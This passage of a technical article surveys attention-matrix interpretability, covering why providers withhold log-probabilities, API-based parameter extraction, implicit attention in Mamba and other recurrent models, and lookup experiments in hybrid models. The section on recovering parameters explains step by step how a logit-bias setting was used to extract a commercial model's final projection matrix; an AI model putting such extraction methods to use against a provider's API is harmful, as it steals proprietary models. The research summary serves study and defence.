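All of this assumes a transformer with softmax attention. If the provider keeps the architecture secret, the model might be a hybrid that uses softmax attention in only a few layers, or a transformer in which some heads attend only to the most recent few thousand tokens.

Pricing and prompt caching are weak evidence of a closed model's architecture. OpenAI sets GPT-6 Sol's standard price for prompts of up to 272,000 tokens and prices longer ones separately. Softmax attention takes more computation per token as the text grows, so such a price step would be consistent with a transformer, but also with a hybrid. A company can also charge more for long prompts because they take up memory or because customers will pay. Prompt caching doesn't show that a model is a transformer either, since a recurrent model can save its state at the end of a prompt and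 continue from there.

### Stated and likely reasons for withholding

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of the reasoning of models like o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI gives more specific reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone who runs them can read. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show this text to end users because it might contain harmful content or reveal something the developer wanted to keep private, such as rules in the model's instructions.

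The reasons for withholding log-probabilities are less clear. One user in the forum thread about GPT-5 guessed that OpenAI had dropped them because it was running a separate softmax just to produce them, which hid information about special tokens (the markers that structure a conversation).

For attention matrices and other internals, the likely reasons are also inferences:

- Serving software does not produce the matrices, and recomputing them would take extra work for a feature that few customers want.
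- Matrices that covered the hidden reasoning tokens would show where in its reasoning a model read most heavily, which might undo some of the secrecy.
- Detailed outputs help competitors. A company can train its own model to imitate another's probabilities, and with enough numbers it may be able to work out some of the parameters.

The last concern has a precedent, because researchers have extracted part of a commercial model through its API.

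### Recovering parameters from outputs

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) targeted the final projection for that extraction. This matrix converts the last hidden vector into logits, and it has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the vector. A model may have 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand entries in its hidden vectors, and this difference can be detected in the logits.

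Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of three tokens, its last vector is a single number *h*, and its projection is the column (1, 2, 3). The logits are then always *h* times this column, such as (2, 4, 6) for one prompt and (−1, −2, −3) for another. An outsider who collects logits for many prompts finds that they all lie on one line. From this, the outsider can tell that the vector has one entry and can recover the column up to a scale factor, since (1, 2, 3) with *h* = 2 gives the same logits as (2, 4, 6) with *h* = 1. In a real model, the logits lie in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries, and a standard matrix calculation finds the space and its dimension.

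The APIs of the time returned only a few log-probabilities per token, so Carlini and colleagues used a setting that adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens. Raising an unlikely token's logit enough brings the token into the short list of log-probabilities. Subtracting the added number from the difference between its log-probability and that of a reference token gives the original difference between their logits. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every logit relative to the reference.

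"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final projection matrices of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The attack also found the hidden vector size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's projection matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

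The final projection comes after the last attention step. An outsider who knew it could turn a full set of logits back into the model's final hidden vector, up to an unknown linear transformation. But that vector combines the effects of every head in every layer, and the projection contains no information about the query and key matrices that produced the attention weights.

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, asked whether a model's outputs could reveal its attention step. They analysed a much simpler model, a single head that reads a sequence of vectors and returns one number. It has two parameters: a matrix W, which combines the query and key matrices, and a vector *v*, which turns each input vector into a value. The outsider can feed in any vectors and see the exact output.

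The method takes two steps, illustrated here for vectors with two entries and *v* = (2, 1):

1. Send sequences of a single vector. The only weight is then 1, so the output is just the vector's value. Sending (1, 0) returns 2 and sending (0, 1) returns 1, which reveals *v*.
2. Send sequences of two vectors, such as (2, 0) followed by (1, 0). Their values are 4 and 2. The output is therefore 2 + 2α, where α is the weight on the first vector. If the output is 3.2, then α = 0.6. The formula for the softmax turns this weight into a difference of scores, log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Here the difference equals the top-left entry of W.

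Each query of this kind reveals one entry, so a model with vectors of size *d* takes *d*² + *d* queries, or about 17 million when *d* is 4,096. In large transformers, a head's query and key vectors are much shorter than the vectors they are computed from, and Bhattamishra and colleagues use this to recover the parameters with far fewer queries.

The method still works when a feed-forward network follows the head, provided the network has no constant terms and the outsider can learn the network some other way. Flipping the sign of every input vector leaves the attention weights unchanged, and subtracting the output for the flipped inputs from the original output cancels the network's nonlinearity.

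The outsider can still estimate W and *v* if the provider adds a small error to each answer, though the error must be smaller for longer vectors. Under stronger assumptions, yes-or-no answers are enough. Rounding or hiding numbers would therefore not protect a model this simple.

Deployed models differ in more important ways. Users send tokens, each with a fixed learned vector, so they can submit the vector (2, 0) only if some token has it. In a model with 60 layers, the input reaches the heads in the upper layers only after every layer below has transformed it. Even in a single layer, an attention step with several heads makes recovery impossible without further assumptions about its structure.

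Bhattamishra and colleagues prove this last point with heads that share the same matrix W. If two such heads contribute 30% and 70% of the output, the model behaves exactly like one in which they contribute 50% each, so no set of queries can distinguish the two models. They also show that recovery is possible if each head's parameters occupy a separate part of the vector space, but they leave practical methods for several heads to future work.

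In their example, the attention weights are the same in both versions, and only the split between the heads cannot be determined. A small change makes the weights unrecoverable too. If the two heads share an attention matrix and their contributions are equal and opposite, they cancel for every input. The heads could then attend to the first token, the last token or the whole text without changing the output. Trained heads are unlikely to cancel exactly, but the example shows that two models can behave identically and have different attention matrices.

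## Recurrent models and the attention matrices derived from them

Mamba is a recurrent architecture with publicly downloadable language models of 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models never compute attention weights, but researchers have used their equations to derive a matrix showing how much each earlier token contributes to a later output.

### How Mamba carries a text forward

Like a transformer, Mamba is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its result to the token's vector. The two differ in how they move information between tokens. An attention head goes back over all earlier tokens for each new token, while Mamba's selective state-space layer keeps a small summary of the past, called the state, and updates it once per token.

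The layer handles each entry of the token's vector, called a channel, separately. If a channel's state is a single number *h*, the rule is

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

yₜ = cₜhₜ

xₜ is the channel's input at token *t* and yₜ is its output. The coefficient aₜ sets how much of the old state remains, bₜ sets how much of the current token enters the state, and cₜ scales the state to produce the output. In a real model, each channel's state contains several numbers with their own coefficients, and the output is the sum of their scaled values.

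"Selective" means that the coefficients depend on the text. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) describes how Mamba computes them. Learned projections turn the current token's vector into B, C and a positive step size Δ. The model then sets *a* = exp(ΔA) and b = ΔB, where A is learned and the same for every token. Since A is negative, *a* lies between 0 and 1. With A = −1, a step size of 0.105 gives *a* = 0.9, which preserves most of the state, and 0.693 gives *a* = 0.5, which halves it. Earlier state-space models such as S4 used the same coefficients for every token, so the influence of one token on another depended only on the distance between them.

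Suppose a text has three tokens with inputs 1, 2 and 3. The coefficients are a₂ = 0.9, a₃ = 0.5, b = (1, 0.5, 1) and c₃ = 2. The state starts at 0.

1. After the first token, the state is 1 × 1 = 1.
2. After the second, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9.
3. After the third, it is 0.5 × 1.9 + 1 × 3 = 3.95, and the output is 2 × 3.95 = 7.9.

After the second token, the layer holds the number 1.9, with no record that 0.9 of it came from the first token and 1.0 from the second. The third step needs only this number and the third token, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Ali and colleagues say Mamba generates text five times as fast as transformers.

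For the same reason, attention rollout has no weights to use. Rollout starts from a row of weights over the earlier tokens, but the layer gets from 1.9 to 7.9 without giving the first or second token its own weight.

### Deriving a matrix from the recurrence

A researcher who has recorded the coefficients can recover the split afterwards by substituting each step into the next. For the third token, this gives

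y₃ = c₃a₃a₂b₁x₁ + c₃a₃b₂x₂ + c₃b₃x₃

The output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights are 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and 2 × 1 = 2.0. These form the third row of the implicit attention matrix, (0.9, 0.5, 2.0). Multiplying each weight by its input and adding the results gives 0.9 + 1.0 + 6.0 = 7.9, the same output as before.

Ali and colleagues write the general entry, for a token *i* and an earlier token *j*, as

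αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Āⱼ₊₁ × Āⱼ₊₂ × … × Āᵢ) B̄ⱼ

where Ā, B̄ and C contain the coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* for all the numbers in the channel's state. When *i* and *j* are the same token, the product in the middle drops out. Entries for later tokens are 0, as they are under a transformer's causal mask.

Mamba applies no softmax, so the row in the example sums to 3.4 instead of 1, and the 2.0 is not a proportion. Entries can also be negative, because B and C come from ordinary linear projections. If c₃ were −2, the row would be (−0.9, −0.5, −2.0).

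An entry also depends on every token between its row and its column. For example, the first token's weight in the output at the third position contains a₂, which the model computed from the second token. Ali and colleagues illustrate the effect with a counting task, in which the model must output the length of the unbroken run of 1s that ends at each position. For the sequence 0, 1, 1 the answers are 0, 1, 2, and for 1, 0, 1 they are 1, 0, 1. A simplified Mamba channel can solve this, because a 0 can reset the state and a 1 can add one to it. Ali and colleagues prove that a single attention head cannot, because at the third position it receives one 0 and two 1s in both sequences and must give the same answer, while the correct answers are 2 and 1. Their proof assumes that the head has no information about positions, which transformers normally have.

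The recurrence also has a restriction that attention does not. In the example, the first token's weight is 1.8 times the second's in rows 2 and 3, and the ratio stays the same in every later row because later coefficients multiply both weights equally. An attention head can put its weight on the first token at one step and on the second at the next. Mamba can do this only by combining several state numbers that fade at different rates.

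The matrix is built from the coefficients of a single run, so it doesn't predict what happens when the text changes. Suppose an experimenter replaces the second token with a placeholder whose input is 0 and for which the model computes a₂ = 0.2. The state becomes 0.2 after the second token and 3.1 after the third, and the output falls from 7.9 to 6.2. The drop is 1.7, but in the matrix the second token contributes only 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The other 0.7 comes from the first token, whose contribution fell from 0.9 to 0.2 because the placeholder's coefficient erased more of the state.

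### Adding the gate, the activation and the convolution

The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba block. Before it, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens just before it, and an activation function called SiLU transforms the result. After it, the block multiplies the output by a gate, a number that it computes from the current token in a separate branch. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, fold all of these parts into one matrix:

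H = W′ α Z M

M is the convolution written as a matrix. Z represents the SiLU activation. SiLU(*x*) equals *x* multiplied by the sigmoid of *x*, a number between 0 and 1, so in a given run it applies one scaling factor per token. W′ contains the gate's value for each token. Z and W′ are both diagonal, so they rescale entries without moving weight from one token to another.

To extend the example, suppose that the sigmoid factors are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, that the convolution adds half of the previous token to each token, and that the gate for the third token is −0.2. (SiLU gates can be slightly negative.)

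1. Z scales the row (0.9, 0.5, 2.0) to (0.54, 0.4, 1.4).
2. M adds half of each token's weight to the token before it, which gives (0.74, 1.1, 1.4).
3. W′ multiplies the row by the gate, which gives (−0.148, −0.22, −0.28).

The recurrence alone gave the first token more weight than the second, and the convolution reversed the order. The gate multiplies a whole row by the same number, so within one channel it changes the size and sign of the weights but not their proportions. The gate matters more when a researcher combines channels, because it determines how much each channel contributes.

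Wolf and colleagues ignore constant terms and leave out the linear layers at the start and end of the block, which mix channels but not tokens.

Similar algebra works for other recurrent models. In RWKV, each channel outputs a weighted average of the values so far. A token's weight depends on its key and decays exponentially with distance. The weights are positive and sum to 1, like softmax weights, but they don't depend on a query from the current token. The model computes the average from running totals, and a gate then scales the result.

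Griffin, from Google DeepMind, uses the rule hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + √(1 − aₜ²) iₜxₜ, where iₜ is an additional gate on the input. The square-root factor grows as aₜ shrinks (it is 0.8 when aₜ is 0.6), so the layer can give a new input a large weight only when it also reduces its previous state. The derived matrices cover Griffin's recurrent layers but not its softmax-attention layers. Wolf and colleagues also give matrices for Mamba-2, RetNet and HGRN.

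### From thousands of matrices to one

A Mamba layer has one implicit matrix per channel, and each is the sum of one inner matrix for every number in the channel's state. Ali and colleagues compare Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a small image model with 384 channels, with a transformer of similar size that has three heads per layer. If each channel's state contains 16 numbers, a Mamba layer has 384 × 16 = 6,144 inner matrices, about 2,000 times as many as the transformer's three. They describe the difference as three orders of magnitude.

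There are too many matrices to inspect one by one, so Ali and colleagues average them over the channels of each layer before applying rollout. They add the identity matrix to each layer's average and multiply the results across layers. If the example's third row were from a layer's average, adding the identity would change it to (0.9, 0.5, 3.0). These rows can have any sum, unlike those in a transformer's rollout, so layers with larger entries have more influence on the result.

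Averaging across channels can also hide a token's influence. If its weight is 0.9 in one channel and −0.9 in another, the average is 0, even though both channels used the token. Ali and colleagues use absolute values when they draw the matrices, but their rollout formula averages the signed values.

They also adapted the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues, whose results depend on which output is being studied. For each layer, they multiply the averaged matrix by the averaged gradient of the block's output and set negative products to 0. They then combine the layers as in rollout. They use the matrix itself in place of the original method's relevance scores, and this substitution gave better results in their experiments.

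*Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (Shirali and Narasimhan, 2025) uses these matrices to interpret a model that judges whether a predicted fit between two proteins is realistic. The model replaces the transformer in an earlier model, PIsToN, with Vision Mamba, and on one difficult benchmark the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking quality, rose from 64.8 to 68.8. Users of PIsToN could look at its attention to see which parts of a protein's surface mattered, and the implicit matrices let users of the new model do the same.

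### Tests on images and text

Both papers on implicit matrices ran their main tests on image classifiers. They compared a small Vision Mamba, which reads an image as a sequence of patches in both directions, with a small vision transformer. In the first test, they blacked out between 10% and 90% of an image's pixels in order of their importance scores and averaged the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy should fall when the most important pixels are blacked out first, so a lower average is better in that case, while a higher average is better when the least important go first. The second test compared the highlighted area with a human outline of the object, using mean intersection over union, which is 100 for a perfect match.

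| Test and method | Transformer | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, with gate, activation and convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first (lower is better): raw matrices | 20.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| Most important first: rollout | 20.6 | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| Most important first: gradient-weighted | 15.4 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| Least important first (higher is better): raw matrices | 40.8 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
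| Least important first: rollout | 43.5 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Least important first: gradient-weighted | 48.1 | 39.6 | 51.3 |
| Match with outline (higher is better): raw matrices | 36.9 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| Match with outline: rollout | 47.9 | 51.5 | 58.5 |
| Match with outline: gradient-weighted | 60.6 | 54.2 | 62.5 |

The comparison between the two Mamba columns is the most informative because both concern the same kind of model, and the fuller matrix did better in every row. Comparisons with the transformer are harder to interpret. Ali and colleagues caution that a better score doesn't make one model more explainable than another. With their matrices, Mamba's accuracy was usually lower than the transformer's whichever pixels were blacked out first, which suggests to them that Mamba is simply more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

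Removing one part at a time from the fuller matrix lowered its match with the outline from 62.5 to 55.8 without the gate and to 50.6 without the convolution, but only to 62.4 without the activation. The recurrence alone scored 53.2, which is higher than the version without the convolution, so adding parts of the block one at a time doesn't necessarily improve the matrix.

The outline test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because it only checks whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object. If a classifier relied on the background, a faithful explanation would score badly.

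The evidence on text is thinner. On film reviews, Ali and colleagues found that their gradient-weighted method worked about as well for a Mamba model with 130 million parameters as the corresponding method did for BERT. Wolf and colleagues compared the two versions of the matrix on science questions, using Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters. In one test, they started from an empty text, restored the words in order of importance and measured how quickly the model recovered its answer. With the fuller matrix, the two models' scores rose from 0.915 to 0.934 and from 0.918 to 0.939. In another, they removed the least important words first and measured how far the logits moved. The fuller matrix reduced this error from 1.765 to 1.588 and from 1.239 to 1.082. By the caption of their results table, both changes would be for the worse, but the paper's text describes them as improvements.

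They also passed the scores to AMPLIFY, a prompting technique that uses explanations of a model's predictions to improve the examples in a prompt. On Snarks, a sarcasm-recognition test, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 45% to 53% with the earlier matrix and to 56% with the fuller one. Over six combinations of model and task, the fuller matrix scored only 1.2 points higher on average, so most of the benefit came from using explanations, whichever matrix produced them.

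### Passing relevance back through Mamba

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, argue that methods based on implicit matrices have the same problems as attention when used as explanations. They instead use layer-wise relevance propagation, guided by the principle of conservation, which is that the tokens' relevance scores should add up to the output score.

The simplest version of the method multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. In a Mamba block, the resulting shares stop adding up to the output in three places.

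The first is the SiLU activation. An input of 2 gives an output of 1.76, and the gradient at that point is 1.09. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives the input a share of 2.18, which is 0.42 more than the output. Treating the sigmoid factor, 0.88, as a constant restores the correct share of 1.76.

The gate causes a similar error because it multiplies two signals that come from the same input. If an input of 3 arrives unchanged in both, the product is 9, but the gradient is 6 and the share is 6 × 3 = 18. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat half of the product as a constant, which reduces the share to 9. Treating one of the two factors as a constant instead worked less well in their tests.

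In the recurrence, the gradient includes each token's effect on the coefficients as well as on the state. As before, treating the coefficients as constants fixes this. In the running example, the three tokens then receive shares of 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0, which add up to the output of 7.9. Each share equals the token's entry in the implicit matrix multiplied by its input, so the two approaches agree for a single channel's recurrence.

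From there, rollout averages the channels and ignores the size of the inputs, whereas relevance propagation follows every channel separately through every layer. Because MambaLRP treats the coefficients as constants, it would also credit the second token with 1.0, although replacing that token lowered the output by 1.7. CP-LRP makes the same simplification when it treats a transformer's softmax weights as fixed.

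In tests on a Mamba language model and an image classifier, the shares from the simple gradient method were far from adding up to the output score. MambaLRP's came close, and the remaining gap was due to constant terms in the model, which don't belong to any input. On one negative film review, MambaLRP's shares were concentrated on the words "so" and "disgusting". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that MambaLRP gave much more faithful explanations than gradient methods, than a basic form of relevance propagation, and than the rollout and gradient-weighted methods of Ali and colleagues. The comparison with Ali and colleagues' methods used the matrices without the gate and convolution, so it doesn't show how MambaLRP compares with the version that includes them.

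The method also takes little compute. A researcher marks the chosen quantities as constants in the software and then needs only one forward and one backward pass.

### Splitting the output token by token

A third approach, LATIM, rewrites the layer's computation so that each output is a sum of contributions from individual tokens. If two channels give a token contributions of 0.9 and −0.9, a decomposition can keep both numbers as a vector of length 1.27, whereas averaging over channels would give 0. LATIM then combines token-to-token contributions across layers using ALTI, an existing method for transformers.

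*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) summarises LATIM's results on machine translation and on generating text from retrieved information. LATIM's heatmaps were more informative than those of MambaLRP and of the implicit matrices, which captured the general structure but missed detail. The results also suggest that Mamba performs poorly on long texts because it focuses only weakly on the relevant tokens.

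The SiLU activation is again the difficulty for LATIM, because a nonlinear function of a sum does not split neatly into one part per token. LATIM has to approximate the split, since an exact one would require changing the model and retraining it. LATIM and MambaLRP are hard to rank because each came out ahead in tests that its own developers ran.

### Intervening on the model

All of these scores estimate what would happen if something in the model changed. With an open-weight model, a researcher can check an estimate by making the change.

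One option is to cut the link between two particular tokens. In a transformer, this means blocking one attention weight. Mamba has no such weight, but the implicit matrix gives the amount to subtract from the output. Subtracting the first token's direct contribution of 0.9 from the third token's output of 7.9 leaves 7.0. This doesn't change the state, so the first token can still influence later outputs, and can still affect the third token through other layers. *Mamba Knockout* is named after this kind of operation.

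Another option is to change the state. Setting it to 0 after the second token lowers the output from 7.9 to 6.0, because it removes everything this channel carried over from both earlier tokens. This is an easy way to test whether a layer depends on earlier tokens at all, but it cannot separate their individual effects.

Many interventions do not need an attention matrix. Because Mamba has a residual stream, activation patching works on it as it does on a transformer. Sen Sharma and colleagues used interventions to study how Mamba recalls facts, and Paulo and colleagues examined whether interpretability methods developed for transformers also work on recurrent models.

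Interventions can also mislead, because a patched vector or a state set to 0 may be unlike anything the model encounters in normal use, and because redundancy can hide an effect, as it can with attention heads.

### A comparison with human gaze

Stefani and colleagues compared explanations of image classifiers with eye-tracking records of people looking at the same images of birds, chest X-rays and faces. The gaze data came from 25 people without training in ornithology for the birds, a single radiologist for the X-rays, and 20 observers for the faces. The models' training data did not include the gaze data.

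Stefani and colleagues used a different explanation method for each architecture, including MambaLRP for Vision Mamba. They measured the overlap and correlation between each explanation and the gaze. Overlap ranges from 0 to 1. Correlation is 1 when the explanation and the gaze rise and fall together across the image, and 0 when they are unrelated. Each cell below gives the overlap first and the correlation second.

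| Model and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ScoreCAM | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.74, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.71 |
| Vision transformer, relevance and gradients | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.34, 0.13 | 0.82, −0.01 | 0.36, −0.11 |

Vision Mamba had the lowest scores on birds and faces, and the highest overlap but lowest correlation on X-rays. Stefani and colleagues conclude that on X-rays the model attends to the right regions but the strength of its attention is uninformative. A map spread almost evenly over the image could also produce high overlap and low correlation if the radiologist's gaze was widely spread. Vision Mamba classified only 64% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 81% for the transformer, so its high overlap doesn't show that it had learned to read them.

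The transformer's results support the same conclusion. Freezing most of its parameters during training on the X-rays raised the overlap with the radiologist's gaze from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered accuracy from 81% to 74%.

The study doesn't support a firm conclusion about MambaLRP or Mamba itself. It used a different explanation method for each architecture, so a difference in scores could come from the architecture or the method. Stefani and colleagues discarded MambaLRP's negative scores because gaze has no negative values. They also describe its gate rule as treating the gate as a constant, the alternative that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had found to work less well. Most importantly, an explanation that agrees with human gaze is plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model, which may classify a bird correctly using features that people don't look at.

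### What these methods need from the model

Every method in this section requires access to the model's internals. Computing the implicit matrices requires the coefficients for each token, and the fuller version also requires the gate and convolution values. MambaLRP requires a backward pass through modified code, and interventions require changing values while the model runs. The experiments used models that researchers had trained themselves or whose weights they could download.

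The amount of data needed to rebuild the recurrence matrices is manageable for whoever runs the model. All channels in a layer share B and C, and A is a fixed parameter, so each layer needs only B, C and one step size per channel for each token. For a hypothetical Mamba model with 60 layers, 4,096 channels and 16 numbers in each channel's state, this comes to about 50 GB for a 100,000-token contract at two bytes per number. Attention matrices for a text of that length took up about 19 TB in the earlier example of a 60-layer transformer. The data for the recurrence matrices grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention matrices grow with its square.

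A provider of a closed recurrent model could therefore compute attribution scores for its customers, but a customer can't derive the coefficients from the text the API returns.

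## Hybrid models, where attention matrices show part of the computation

A hybrid model combines recurrent layers with a smaller number of softmax-attention layers. The softmax layers compute attention matrices, which anyone who has the weights can read. The recurrent layers also move information between tokens, but they don't compute any such matrices.

Developers combine recurrent and softmax layers because each makes up for a weakness of the other. A recurrent layer takes little compute, but its fixed-size state loses exact details. A softmax layer can go back to any earlier token, but it needs more compute as the text gets longer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 small models to find out how many softmax layers a hybrid needs. Scores on general language benchmarks hardly depended on the ratio of recurrent to softmax layers,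 but recall of details from a text improved with more softmax layers. They recommend three to six recurrent layers for each softmax layer.

### Which models are hybrids

Recent open-weight hybrids include Alibaba's Qwen3.5, IBM's Granite 4.0-H, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, built Qwen3.5-9B from eight repetitions of the same pattern, three recurrent layers followed by one softmax layer. Other hybrids use fewer softmax layers:

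| Model | Recurrent layers | Softmax-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 8 |
| Granite 4.0-H (1B and 7B) | 36 | 4 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 24 | 4 |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 28 | 4 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 26 | 12, limited to the latest 2,048 tokens |

The recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5 and Mamba-2 in Granite 4.0-H and Nemotron-H. In both types, the state is a matrix that stores values under keys, and a query computed from the current token reads out the values whose keys match it. Researchers often call these layers linear attention, although the layers never compute a weight for each earlier token.

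Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, runs softmax attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer and adds their results. Alternating whole layers is more common, according to *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026).

Attention rollout on Qwen3.5-9B would have matrices for only 8 of the 32 layers. Skipping the other 24, which are recurrent, means assuming that they move no information between tokens. A researcher could instead compute implicit attention matrices for the recurrent layers, or trace contributions back through the recurrent memory to the input tokens, as *DeltaTrace* (2026) does for Gated DeltaNet.

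### A dictionary lookup in Qwen3.5-9B

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) examines how hybrid models from the Qwen3.5 and Granite families perform a simple lookup. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and a question about one of them, such as "What is the value of mango?" The prompt also supplies the start of the answer, so the next token should be "wood". The intact models answered at least 99 of the 100 prompts correctly.

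Zeng and colleagues first looked for the layer where the answer appears. They cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn and converted the vector at that point into a prediction. With layers 0 to 18, the model did no better than guessing among the eight values. Adding layer 19, a softmax layer they call the reader, closed two-thirds of the gap between guessing and the full model's accuracy.

They then removed each block of three recurrent layers by setting its output to zero at every token, leaving the softmax layers and feed-forward networks in place.

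- **Layers 0 to 2, the first block.** Accuracy fell to 0.01, although every softmax layer was intact. Removing layer 0 alone reduced it to 0.05.
- **Layers 16 to 18, just before the reader.** Accuracy stayed at 1.00. But the reader's attention to the correct dictionary entry, measured from the last token of the prompt, fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The correct value's lead over a wrong one halved, from 23.8 to 11.6 logits.

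Zeng and colleagues replaced the first block with a linear formula that processes each token separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. Accuracy on the lookup returned to 1.00, though the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. For this task, the first block only has to put each token into a form that later layers can use.

To test what the block before the reader does, they used pairs of prompts that contained the same dictionary but asked about different words, such as "banana" and "ginger". When they copied the block's output at the last token from the banana prompt into the ginger prompt, the model gave banana's value in 99 of 100 such pairs, and the reader's attention moved to the banana entry. Copying the output of any other recurrent block never changed the answer. With two other wordings of the task, the success rates were 97% and 98%.

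### Where the lookup lands and what chose it

An attention weight depends on how well a query matches a key, so changing either one can change the weight. Suppose the banana entry has the key (1, 0) and the ginger entry has the key (0, 1). A query of (3, 0) gives scores of 3 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.95 and 0.05. A query of (0, 3) reverses the weights, even though the keys are the same.

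Zeng and colleagues tested whether the recurrent block controls the reader's query or its keys. When they recomputed the reader's attention with the query from a run without the block and the keys from the normal run, the reader put most weight on the correct entry in only about half of the prompts. With the normal query and the keys from the run without the block, it did so in every prompt. So the block mainly determines the query.

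The block's recurrent state holds the information about which entry to look up. Zeng and colleagues copied only this state, taken just before the last token, from one prompt into another, and the model gave the first prompt's answer in 99% of cases. Copying the block's input at the last token instead had no effect.

The reader's attention matrix therefore shows that it attended to "banana", but not why. Attention matrices in a pure transformer have the same limitation, but a researcher can trace the query back through the matrices of earlier layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, the layers just before the reader are recurrent and have no attention matrices.

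In the removal experiment, the model still answered correctly even though the layer 19 reader's attention to the correct entry almost disappeared. Softmax layers 23 and 27 recovered the value, probably using a weaker signal from the recurrent blocks after the reader. Anyone who looked only at layer 19 would have concluded that the model had lost track of the entry.

Ablation can mislead here too. When the block before the reader is present, its output determines the answer, yet accuracy is still 1.00 when the block is removed. The backup is weaker in smaller models, where removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0.00 in the 1B Granite model.

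### The case that only attention retrieves

A year earlier, Michalak and Abreu (2025) had concluded in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. They tested two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6 on finding one sentence about San Francisco in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. They ranked the heads by how concentrated their attention was, kept the most concentrated ones and set the others' outputs to zero.

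With no attention heads left, all three models scored 0% on retrieval. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, which helps recurrent models recall details, did not restore this ability. Removing all attention from Jamba lowered its score by about 42 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but by only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks.

These results show that the models need attention to retrieve, but Michalak and Abreu never removed the recurrent layers, so those layers may also contribute. In the models Zeng and colleagues studied, removing the first recurrent layer alone destroyed retrieval.

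The claim that about 15% of the heads are enough is also uncertain. Michalak and Abreu report near-perfect retrieval in Jamba with 5 of 32 heads per layer, but elsewhere in the paper they write that accuracy began to fall with fewer than 27 heads and dropped to zero at 6.

Another test on RecurrentGemma-2B changed the attention weights directly. The unmodified model scored 50.3%. Blocking attention to the target sentence while the model wrote its answer reduced the score to 3.7%, and blocking attention to everything else raised it to 85.7%. Giving every token in the target sentence the same average weight also reduced the score to 3.7%, so the exact weights mattered. However, Michalak and Abreu suspect that their averaging was too crude, because the weight normally peaks on the word the model has to write next.

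### Facts from attention, language from the recurrent state

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated what the softmax layers and the recurrent layers carry forward from a text. After a hybrid model reads a text, its softmax layers hold stored keys and values, and its recurrent layers hold states. Afendulev and colleagues kept one of these, deleted the other and then asked the model a question.

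| Qwen3.5-4B | Both kept | Keys and values only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Answer in the requested language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

When the text was an instruction to answer only in French, a model with just the keys and values replied in English to a greeting. Qwen3.5-9B with just the keys and values could still name the requested language 90% of the time, so the instruction was available but did not control the answer.

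Deleting half of a model's memory creates a situation that never occurs in normal use, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the keys and values from one text with the recurrent state from another. The two texts contained different dictionaries and instructions to answer in different languages. In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, every answer used the dictionary value from the first text and the language requested in the second. The same happened at least 98% of the time in Kimi Linear but about 72% of the time in Falcon-H1-34B, so the division between the two kinds of memory is less strict in some models.

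In these hybrids, attention matrices could show where a fact in the answer came from without showing why the answer is in German. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the recurrent state shapes how the model responds but does not work as a memory for looking up particular items.

### Lookups after the last attention layer

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found evidence that it does in some hybrids. They used questions that require two lookups. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to find the owner, Alice, before it can answer "Where is the ball?"

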